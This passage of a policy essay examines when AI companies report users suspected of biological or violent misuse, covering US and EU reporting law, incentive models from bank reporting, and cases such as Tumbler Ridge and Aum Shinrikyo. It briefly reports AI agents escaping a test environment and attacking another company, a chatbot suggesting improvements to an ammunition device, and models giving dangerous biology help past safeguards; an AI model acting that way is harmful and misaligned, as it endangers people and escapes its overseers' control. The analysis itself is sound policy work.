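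*Emergency* is also undefined, but the history of the wording helps clarify it. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in *immediate* danger. In 2002 Congress removed "immediate" from the exception for communications and replaced "reasonably believes" with a good-faith test. OpenAI's policy of referring cases when a risk is imminent and credible is therefore stricter than the exception requires.

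The exception still requires a need for disclosure "without delay", which is harder to show in biological cases than in a threatened shooting. If a user has threatened colleagues and seems to have obtained a toxin, that is an emergency on any reading. The case is less clear if the user is months away from producing anything. One argument is that the emergency already exists, because the police may lose their chance to intervene while the company waits. The opposing argument is that the police have time to seek a court order. The invented grant application would not qualify for the exception under either argument, since nobody has found evidence of danger to anyone.

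Even in a real emergency, the exception covers only information related to the emergency. For example, a company that reports a threat to a workplace shouldn't include the user's unrelated conversations about a divorce.

Other exceptions are less useful. A company may disclose contents if the user consents, and it may disclose what it needs to protect its own rights or property. It may also give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a conversation found by a classifier built to look for such conversations is hard to describe as inadvertently obtained.

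The act may not protect chatbot conversations. Congress wrote it for email and for businesses that rented time on distant computers. A chatbot arguably provides the second kind of service, but the act then bans disclosing contents only if the company holds the data solely to store or process it and has no permission to use it for anything else. Many AI companies' terms let them use conversations to improve their models. If the act doesn't apply, the company has more freedom under federal law to report a weak suspicion, though its own promises and other privacy laws still apply. A cautious lawyer would probably assume the act applies, because a user who wins a claim under it can recover at least $1,000.

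### Four rules and one case

Some state and European rules do require reports. To see how they work, suppose a company finds that its model has given a user dangerous help with a biological agent. It bans the account but doesn't know whether the user has used the answers.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Report required in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases means actual death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
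| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | The state, through an office in its Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" that leads to harm such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
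| Article 18 of the EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly | Police or judicial authorities in the member state concerned | Yes, if the company suspects such a crime and counts as a hosting service |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the routes it lists is expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the developer has to report only "harm resulting from the materialization" of such a risk, and in this case there is no known harm.

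The 24-hour rule applies only when something that already counts as a critical safety incident also poses an imminent risk. A developer that discovers a user's plan before anyone is hurt therefore has no duty under it. A developer apparently wouldn't have to report a user who poisoned one person with the model's help either, since a single death is below the threshold of 50.

Another part of SB 53 applies before harm occurs. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees could include a reviewer who disagrees with a decision to close a file. They may report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but do not have to.

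New York came closer to covering the case in the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025. That version included some events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a critical failure of technical controls. A safeguard failure that let dangerous biological help through would arguably have qualified. Amendments finalised in 2026 brought the act's definitions close to California's and removed much of this earlier trigger, though New York kept its shorter deadline.

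The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for harm, since one death is enough, and the link to the AI system can be indirect, but the incident still has to lead to harm. The voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines for the most powerful general-purpose models. A company that signs it reports serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a death within ten days, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen.

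The code also commits companies to updating a model's safety report if they have reason to think their argument for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. If the model gave a real user dangerous help, that might well require such an update. The AI Office would then learn that the model's safeguards had failed, but not necessarily who the user was.

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is the only one of the four rules aimed at suspects. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting that a life-threatening crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen must inform the authorities. The duty applies even without confirmed harm or an imminent threat. If the service can't tell which member state is concerned, it must inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

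It is uncertain whether this covers chatbots. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and defined hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. A saved chat history or an uploaded file seems to fit that definition. The model's answer fits less well because the user didn't provide it. However, Article 18 applies to any information that a hosting service becomes aware of. A business service under zero data retention stores almost nothing, so it probably isn't hosting. Until a court decides, a company that suspects a user in Europe of planning an attack would be wise to act as though Article 18 applies.

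### The problem of confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues found that, in most cases, SB 53 and the EU AI Act require a company to report only after harm has occurred. The text of the two statutes supports this finding, with a few corrections. For stolen *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, Gomez and colleagues quote a clause from the whistleblower part of SB 53, under which the theft must result in death, injury or property damage. The definition that governs reports to the state covers only death or bodily injury.

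Gomez and colleagues also identify only one trigger that works without confirmed harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the test case, a user rather than a model may have deceived the company, so this trigger doesn't apply. The EU code arguably contains another, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. Neither covers dangerous biological advice. Gomez and colleagues did not examine Article 18, which isn't specifically an AI rule.

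The harm requirement matters more for biology than for many other risks, because the AI company that sees the conversation may never hear of the victims. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so in such a case the reporting period might never begin.

Legislators had some reason to require harm before a report is due. An injury is easier to verify than a suspicion, and an emergency office that received every biology flag would soon be overloaded, like the police in the previous section. These laws are also mainly meant to help governments learn from failures of AI systems. A report after two weeks may be soon enough for that purpose, but the deadline is poorly suited to catching a poisoner. A narrower rule could cover only cases where the model gave dangerous help, which would leave out the far larger number of refused requests and innocent questions.

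### Where a report can go

For an AI company in the United States, the most direct contact is probably one of the FBI's *weapons of mass destruction coordinators*, agents in the bureau's field offices who deal with local universities, companies, health departments and police forces. A coordinator can bring in specialists at headquarters, who organise the credibility assessment described earlier. The company can therefore send its biologist's view of the chat log to someone who knows what to do with it, which an officer answering a general police number may not.

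DNA companies already use this channel. In 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued guidance recommending that a company ask who will use the material and why if the sequence or the customer raises concern. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the company should withhold the order and contact the nearest FBI coordinator. The guidance also recommends keeping records for at least eight years.

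The guidance for DNA companies is voluntary. In 2024 the White House added a framework that used federal research funding to push laboratories towards suppliers that screen their orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. DNA companies still have a clearer trigger for reporting than AI companies, because unresolved doubt about an order is enough, even if nobody has been hurt. That trigger is easier to apply to orders than to conversations. A DNA company can delay shipping an order while the FBI makes inquiries, but an AI company can't withdraw an answer the user has already received.

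AI companies can also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. If one company finds a new way to bypass its biological safeguards, the others can check whether it works on theirs. A warning about a network of resellers could help them find the same operator, as Anthropic tried to do with the relay platform.

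Sharing information about a particular user is harder. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, it lets a company give a competitor the user's account details, but not the contents of the conversations unless there is an exception such as consent. The competitor would then have a name and a warning without the text that might explain the warning, and could mistake a weak suspicion for a finding. The warning would be more useful if the sender stated how strong the evidence is and whether it has identified a person or only an account.

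### What can be done with a weak report

The FBI can start looking into a report without proof. Under guidelines that the US attorney general issued in 2008, agents can open an *assessment* without any particular factual basis if they have an authorised purpose. They may then search public and government records, interview people and watch someone in public. If they have information or an allegation that a crime may be under way, they can open a *preliminary investigation*, in which they may use more methods. To search a home, they normally need a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause.

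A weak report can also help preserve evidence. Section 2703 of the criminal code lets the authorities require an online service to preserve a user's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without a judge's approval. They still need legal process, such as a warrant for the contents of messages, to make the company hand anything over. If an AI company routinely deletes conversations after a month, an early request could keep them from being lost before investigators obtain a warrant.

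For the invented grant application, a coordinator could find out more than the AI company could alone. The coordinator could compare the name with earlier threats or suspicious DNA orders. A match would be strong new evidence if the other report arose separately. If there is no match, the coordinator might ask the university's biosafety officer whether the project exists and then close the file.

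Other recipients can do much less about a suspect. California's Office of Emergency Services can collect incident reports and publish anonymised summaries, but it isn't a police force. The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer and require changes to a model. A competing developer can close the suspect's account on its own service. A company that has reported an incident to one of them may still need to call the police.

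### Privacy and civil liberties

In 2015 Congress considered a duty to report suspected users. A Senate intelligence bill would have required online services to report "actual knowledge of any terrorist activity", including apparent crimes involving the distribution of information about weapons of mass destruction. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected that the term was too vague. They feared that companies would report lawful speech to protect themselves, and that users would avoid discussing controversial subjects. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the bill until its supporters removed the provision. The same objection would apply to a duty to report anyone who asks about biological weapons, since that group includes students, novelists and people worried by the news.

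The Fourth Amendment also limits what Congress can require, because it restricts searches by the government but not searches that private companies choose to make. If Congress ordered AI companies to search every conversation, courts might treat them as government agents, and defendants could try to have the evidence excluded. The child-exploitation statute avoids this problem by requiring providers to report what they find without requiring them to search. A similar rule for biological threats would place the heaviest reporting burden on companies with good monitoring.

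Both officials and criminals have abused emergency disclosure. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had used more than 700 "exigent letters" between 2003 and 2006 to get telephone records, often when there was no emergency. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and forged emergency requests. An AI company should therefore verify who is asking, using contact details it has found itself, and be wary of an official who claims an emergency but won't describe it.

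Europe's General Data Protection Regulation recognises that a company can have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security to the authorities. It is much stricter about private collections of data on criminal offences, so a list of suspected weapon-makers shared among AI companies would be harder to justify than a single report to the police. A scientist on such a list could lose access to every major model without a court considering the evidence.

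False reports also do damage that the police can't easily repair. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's groin at a nurse's request so that a doctor could examine an infection. Google's software flagged the images, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of his emails and photographs.

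## Why organisations stay silent or report too much

A company that refers a user to the police uses staff time, takes a legal risk and may lose a customer. If the referral prevents a poisoning, it saves strangers who will probably never hear of it. The company therefore has reason to report less than the public would want. Banks and social media companies, by contrast, face penalties for missing a crime but not for raising a false alarm, and they have sent more reports than the authorities can properly read.

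### Who sees the danger and who pays

Developers are often the only ones who see the early signs of misuse, but they rarely see any resulting harm and have the least incentive to report. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and treat it as an argument for compulsory reporting.

They don't explain why that incentive is so weak, but the expected-loss rule suggests a reason. The company pays much of the cost of a referral, while most of the loss from a missed threat falls on other people. Suppose a referral costs the company $20,000, and a missed poisoning would cost it $200,000 in legal fees and bad publicity. If a referral has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the poisoning, a company that counted only its own losses would refer a user when the threat was at least 20 per cent likely, whereas the threshold for society in the earlier example was 1 per cent.

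### Reasons to say nothing

A company faces legal risk whether it reports a user or stays silent. A user can sue over a wrongful disclosure, and a victim's lawyers can use a closed file to show that the company suspected the attacker and did nothing. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that developers already risk legal exposure if their models contribute to real harm. A lawyer worried about both kinds of claim might advise the company to investigate less, because it is hard to blame a company for ignoring a suspicion it never had.

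Regulators can act faster than courts. After Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, US officials feared that users could get round its safeguards. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions. Another developer that discovers a flaw in its biological safeguards might reasonably wonder whether it would lose the product by telling the government. A predictable process would make developers less afraid to report such flaws, but SecureBio complains that officials conveyed their concerns through informal talks instead of an established process.

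A referral can also damage a company's reputation, because it suggests that the product may have helped someone dangerous. Quietly banning the user attracts no attention unless an employee tells a journalist, as happened at OpenAI.

User privacy is a better reason for restraint. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and things they would never do, and some would stop if they thought staff were passing conversations to the police. But privacy is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not report anyone, and outsiders can't easily tell a principled refusal from a self-interested one.

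Organisations also risk losing customers. A biologist whose account is suspended over a vaccine project may move to a competitor and take the whole laboratory with them. A drug company might not buy a service if it thought a misunderstanding could lead to a visit from the FBI.

Some managers fear wasting police time. A run of useless referrals could make an officer slower to open the next one, so it makes sense to investigate before calling. But a company rarely knows what information the police already have. A name that means nothing to the company's reviewer might match a suspicious DNA order, so a company that closes the file to save police time is only guessing that the report would be useless to them.

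### Commercial pressure at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal's investigation of ChatGPT users included claims about commercial pressure. According to The Decoder, it reported that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

OpenAI had already made a similar argument in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025. It discusses a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a holiday show or someone building a bomb. A model trained only to refuse or comply handles such questions badly. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to make its answer safe instead of deciding whether to answer, and it claims that this improved both safety and helpfulness. Fewer refusals need not mean more danger if the model reliably leaves out the harmful details. The method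 didn't always work, if the Journal is right that experts judged some answers "deadly accurate", a phrase that Pearl quotes.

The other claim was that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. Such a rating has commercial consequences because, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A rating below "High" would remove that obligation.

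The change wasn't necessarily improper. When OpenAI released the model, it rated the reasoning version High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The release's safety document, *GPT-5*, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Further tests might have justified a lower rating, or managers might have wanted fewer restrictions.

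In the replies that Pearl and International Business Times UK relay, OpenAI discusses refusals and referrals and says that it evaluates models before release, but it doesn't explain why the rating changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* treats two models released in August 2026 as High in biology and chemistry, so the company did not abandon the stricter rating permanently.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes similar pressure in a later case about computer security. It reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't doing enough about security, months before its AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. OpenAI says it is committed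 to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. The executives' choice turned out badly, but it is easy to understand, because the harm from delaying a release is certain and immediate, whereas the attack was only a possibility when the employees wrote. A manager deciding whether to pursue a weak report about a biologist faces the same choice.

### How heavier fines can make reports useless

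*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) uses the example of money laundering to show how punishing organisations for staying silent can go wrong.

In his model, a bank handles a transfer that is money laundering with probability α. If the bank monitors the transfer, it may receive a high (suspicious) or low (reassuring) signal, which is correct with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. There is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

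Bayes's rule gives the probability of laundering after each signal:

- after a high signal, β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))
- after a low signal, β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

Let F be the fine, I the chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transfer, and c the cost of filing a report. In simplified form, the bank reports whenever

β × I × F > c.

Suppose 10 per cent of transfers are criminal and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. Then β₁ is 50 per cent and β₀ is about 1.2 per cent. If I is 5 per cent and a report costs $100, the bank starts to report high signals once the fine exceeds $4,000, and low signals too once it exceeds $164,000.

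Between those two amounts, half of the bank's reports are correct. Above $164,000, the bank reports every transfer and only 10 per cent of its reports are correct. The government already knew that rate before the bank had looked at anything, so the reports no longer add any information, even though the bank is as careful as the fine makes it.

Takáts also concludes that the fine should be *lower* for more harmful crimes. The government will put more effort into investigating these crimes, so the same fine puts more pressure on the bank to report. If I doubles to 10 per cent in the example, the bank starts reporting everything once the fine reaches $82,000. Legislators would probably be tempted to do the opposite for biological weapons and set the highest fine they could.

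As evidence, Takáts notes that fines and reports both rose in the United States after the Patriot Act of 2001, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. By contrast, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities and found that inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible because an inspector can look at how a bank reaches its decisions, whereas the fine in Takáts's model depends only on whether the bank missed something.

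In the United States, the fine for an AI company that fails to refer a dangerous user is roughly zero, so the model predicts too few reports. Public anger can take the place of a fine. OpenAI's referrals apparently rose steeply after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. This might mean that it was reporting too little before, or that it is now reporting weak cases to protect itself. The share of referrals that the police found useful would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

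The bank in the model can say only "suspicious" or nothing, but an AI company can send the relevant conversation with a grade for each claim. The police can then tell a cautious report of a weak case from a report of a strong one, as long as they have time to read the grades.

### What happens to 4.8 million bank reports

US financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN (2026), the Treasury agency that collects them. They filed 4.3 million in 2022. Penalties have grown too. The largest fine Takáts mentioned was $50 million, while FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in total in the 2025 fiscal year.

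Few of the reports concern people the FBI is already pursuing. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes, including those for complex financial crime and international terrorism. Their suspects appeared in about 20,000, or 0.4 per cent, of the year's reports. That share understates how useful the reports are, because other agencies also read them and a report may become important only years later.

In the 2025 fiscal year, 88.6 per cent of the cases that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation branch opened had at least one bank filing about the main suspect, but only 11.7 per cent of its investigations began with a filing. So the filings seem much more useful for looking into a known suspect than for prompting an investigation. FinCEN's own survey had more favourable results, with 86 per cent of respondents saying that the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination.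 But FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

An archive would be less useful for biological misuse, because an early report is meant to alert someone before there is a suspect. It would also hold records on many students and vaccine researchers, who might reasonably object to being in a police database for asking a question about viruses.

### The child-exploitation tip line

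The American clearing house for reports of child exploitation has had similar trouble. In April 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the clearing house's tip line, the CyberTipline. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and their colleagues interviewed 66 people from the platforms, the clearing house, law enforcement and elsewhere. Police officers told them there were too many reports to investigate and that they often couldn't tell which to take first. A report that would lead police to a child who was being abused could look almost the same as one that would lead nowhere.

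Some of the trouble came from careless reporting. Platforms left out details that would have identified a suspect, or failed to mark an image as a widely shared meme. The law also caused some of it, because police in many places needed a warrant to open a file that nobody at the platform had viewed. An AI company could create the same difficulty by forwarding conversations that only a classifier had screened, so a human reviewer's note would be worth including for legal as well as practical reasons.

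The REPORT Act, which became law a few weeks after the study, made platforms preserve the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, which helps officers with a long queue. But the Act also added new crimes to the list that platforms must report, and it raised the maximum fine for a large platform's first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. Takáts's model suggests that this will produce more weak reports.

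The number of reports nevertheless fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because platforms began to bundle related reports. Bundling would also suit reports of biological misuse, because one file on a relay platform and its dozens of customers would be far more useful to an investigator than dozens of separate warnings.

AI has since led to a new kind of high-volume reporting. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the clearing house had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had scanned data it was collecting to train AI models. Amazon said it deliberately set its filter to catch too much. It didn't say where the material came from, so the clearing house couldn't act on the reports.

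### Do developers publicise threats for their own benefit?

Critics suspect the motives of companies that talk about threats in public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it. A month later Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar charge about Anthropic's report on a cyber-espionage campaign, and said the real aim was to have freely available models regulated out of existence.

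Anthropic's report of September 2026 revived the charge that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are. Combs mentions this charge in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* and quotes an X user who also blamed the media for repeating Anthropic's claims without asking meaningful questions. On the other side, Combs quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to stand up to the technology companies. Neither the X user nor Sanders claims to have examined Anthropic's evidence.

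Outside experts have examined what chatbots can say about biological weapons. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release and was horrified when it told him how to plan a massacre. Relman has advised the US government on biological threats, so he can judge the danger without relying on an AI company. Experts also reviewed the ChatGPT conversations in the Journal's story. These experts' judgements make it hard to dismiss the danger as marketing, but the experts can't confirm what Anthropic wrote about its five cases.

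Anthropic's report is mixed evidence about the company's motives. A company that wanted only to look powerful probably wouldn't have described its help to the bird flu researcher as mostly clerical, or admitted that its filter did little to impede the toxin work and that a banned operator was back within days. But the report also recommends trusted access, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one, and which the makers of freely downloadable models can't enforce at all. Anthropic may believe everything in the report and still benefit from that recommendation.

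The charge matters for triage mainly because it discourages companies from publishing anything. A company that discloses a weak case attracts suspicion that a silent competitor avoids. The charge applies less to confidential referrals, since a company gains little publicity from a report that only the FBI reads.

### Which remedies change which incentive

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps. US banks have one that stops customers from suing them over a suspicious activity report. SecureBio proposes another for AI developers that submit their models to independent testing and deal with the risks the testers find. This would weaken the incentive to avoid looking for risks. SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in the proposal, but the reasoning is sound. A similar safe harbour for triage could protect a company that investigated a flagged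 account properly, whether it then referred the user or closed the file. It would need to cover both outcomes because, if it covered only referrals, a nervous company would refer every flagged user.

Whistleblower laws protect employees rather than the company, which helps when a reviewer finds something alarming and a manager doesn't want to hear about it. California's SB 53 protects some such employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect those who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Without a safe official channel, employees may go to journalists, and the public then learns about the company's failure long after the police could have acted against the user.

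Some banking specialists also want to pay whistleblowers. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) draws on American experience to assess rewards for people who reveal severe failures by banks to follow anti-money-laundering rules. FinCEN has run such a programme since 2021 and evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, but it won't invite applications for awards until it has finished writing the programme's rules. Rewards would be difficult to copy for AI because American programmes usually pay a share of the penalty, and a company that breaks no law by staying silent pays no penalty. A reward could also tempt employees to search through private conversations for something to report.

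Aviation has a gentler approach. Gomez and colleagues point to the international rule that countries investigate near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) without assigning blame. They found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation involved no crime or accident. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons.

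An AI company could report its own mistakes in the same way, such as a filter that let a dangerous answer through or an analyst who closed a file too early. Other companies could then check for the same weakness. But a report without names would not help the police find a suspect, so the company would have to send them the names separately. Pilots who report also get immunity from a possible licence suspension. Immunity is worth much less to an AI company that faces no penalty.

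Independent reviewers change the incentives only if they can speak publicly about what they find. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* describes a tester, apparently Relman, who would not name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement, although he considered the company's later safety measures ineffective. SecureBio says companies often decide what outside testers may examine and have no obligation to act on the results. Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and give a seal of approval to those that pass, which would reward good safeguards with a better reputation. To help with triage, the reviewers would also need to read a random sample of closed files, since a company has little reason to publicise the threats it missed.

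Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report to discourage weak ones, because every extra report makes the others harder to notice. Charging a company for warning the police about a possible poisoner would be perverse. Requiring a short assessment by a biologist would also discourage weak reports, because it takes effort, and it would make the reports more useful. The police could waive the assessment in an emergency.

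Feedback from the authorities would help with both silence and over-reporting. A company that learned that one in five of its referrals had been useful would have less reason to worry about wasting police time, and one that learned that none had been could raise its threshold for reporting. Banks now get some feedback of this kind. FinCEN runs meetings where banks and investigators exchange information, and in March 2025 the IRS announced a partnership with the private sector called Feedback in Response to Strategic Threats. Investigators often can't discuss an open case, but they could tell an AI company months later whether a referral was useful, useless or about someone they already knew about. Reviewers would then have a better basis for their next decisions than most have now.

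## What happened when warnings were passed on late

Most decisions to close a file are never tested, because nobody can connect them to a later event. A school shooting in Canada and two anthrax attacks are exceptions. In all three cases, somebody had part of the evidence well before it reached a person who could use it.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had examined her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and decided against a referral, using a test of imminent and credible risk. The attack did not involve biology, but the case is relevant to biological reports because OpenAI later cited the same test to the Wall Street Journal when asked about users seeking poisons and weapons.

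In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers read it. According to the Journal's anonymous sources, cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, she had described scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Townhall's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Mass Shooter for Violent Content* (2026) adds that some of them urged managers to call. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

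CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for not alerting police sooner. The account did not appear to meet the company's test for referral, and OpenAI said it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns.

The police also knew of her mental health problems and had removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. OpenAI's reviewers presumably knew none of this, and the police had not seen the conversations. An officer who had both sets of information in June 2025 would have had a good reason to go back and ask about guns. Another visit might not have prevented the attack, since the earlier ones had not and the attack was still eight months away.

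The ban also made her harder to monitor. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public (O'Leary, 2026). In November the magazine Mother Jones published conversations from the months before the attack, in which ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and then suggested improvements, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If she wrote any of those messages after June 2025, she probably used the second account.

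This may explain why descriptions of the case conflict. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, states that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, while OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible or imminent planning. Both could be right if the planning came after the ban. Outsiders may soon be able to check. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the conversations made public, with narrow redactions for passages such as tactical advice on weapons. The judge, who was hearing lawsuits by victims, their families and the province, also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding doesn't settle the question for other cases, but it gives companies less reason to cite the act as an obstacle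 to a referral.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

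The letter says OpenAI began working with these experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, the closed file met the company's own test for a time and nobody reopened it. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A company should do this review whenever it lowers its threshold, without waiting for a minister to ask.

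Solomon was not satisfied with the letter. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that he said he had seen no detailed plan for putting the commitments into practice. Before the letter arrived, ministers had threatened to write changes into two planned bills on privacy and online harms, according to The Logic.

According to its April account of the policy, OpenAI still notifies the police only when a risk is imminent and credible, so the new criteria do little for biological cases that develop slowly.

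### Kameido

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. It had earlier tried to cause an anthrax epidemic in Tokyo, and almost nobody noticed. Hiroshi Takahashi and colleagues reconstructed the attempt in the journal Emerging Infectious Diseases in 2004.

On 29 June 1993 people living near the group's eight-storey building in Kameido, in the east of the city, complained to local environmental health officials about a foul smell. The officials asked to inspect the building, but members refused. Air samples taken outside showed no obvious cause. The next day the officials received 41 complaints. On 1 July neighbours reported loud noises and a mist from a structure on the roof, and officials collected some fluid from the building's exterior. The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, soon agreed to stop using the rooftop device and leave the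 building. When officials got inside on 16 July, the equipment was gone and there were black stains on the walls.

The smell had stopped, so the officials had resolved the residents' complaint. They learned what caused the smell only after police arrested members of the group in 1995. Between 1999 and 2001, scientists grew anthrax bacteria from a stored sample of the fluid. The strain matched one used in Japan to vaccinate animals, which helps explain why nobody is known to have caught the disease.

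A bacterial culture in July 1993 would have revealed the attack, but the officials had no reason to order one for a bad smell. They could more realistically have called the police, because the occupants had refused an inspection and there were reports of an unexplained mist. Many people already suspected the group over the 1989 disappearance of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who opposed it, and his wife and baby son. Members of the group had murdered all three.

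Even so, the police might not have acted in time. In July 1994 residents near the group's compound at Kamikuishiki, close to Mount Fuji, complained of fumes. Police tested the soil and found a residue of sarin production, which the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported on 1 January 1995. The police planned a raid for 22 March, but on 20 March members of the group released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed at least 13 people.

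### One fast warning and one slow closure

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died.

The first warning was passed on quickly. Robert Stevens, a photo editor for a tabloid publisher in Florida, arrived at hospital on 2 October, feverish and confused. Larry Bush, an infectious disease specialist, examined his spinal fluid under a microscope and saw bacteria that looked like anthrax. The United States had not recorded a case of inhaled anthrax since 1976, so a contaminated sample or a harmless related bacterium was also a reasonable explanation. Bush still telephoned Jean Malecki, the county health director, the same day. A state laboratory confirmed the diagnosis on 4 October, and Stevens died the next day.

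The call came too late for Stevens, but it helped other patients. Several people in New York and New Jersey already had skin anthrax from the first letters, and their doctors had mistaken it for other conditions, such as spider bites. After the Florida case was in the news, some of those doctors reconsidered their diagnoses.

The response at Brentwood, Washington's main mail-sorting centre, was much slower. A letter to Senator Tom Daschle had passed through it before an aide opened the envelope on 15 October.

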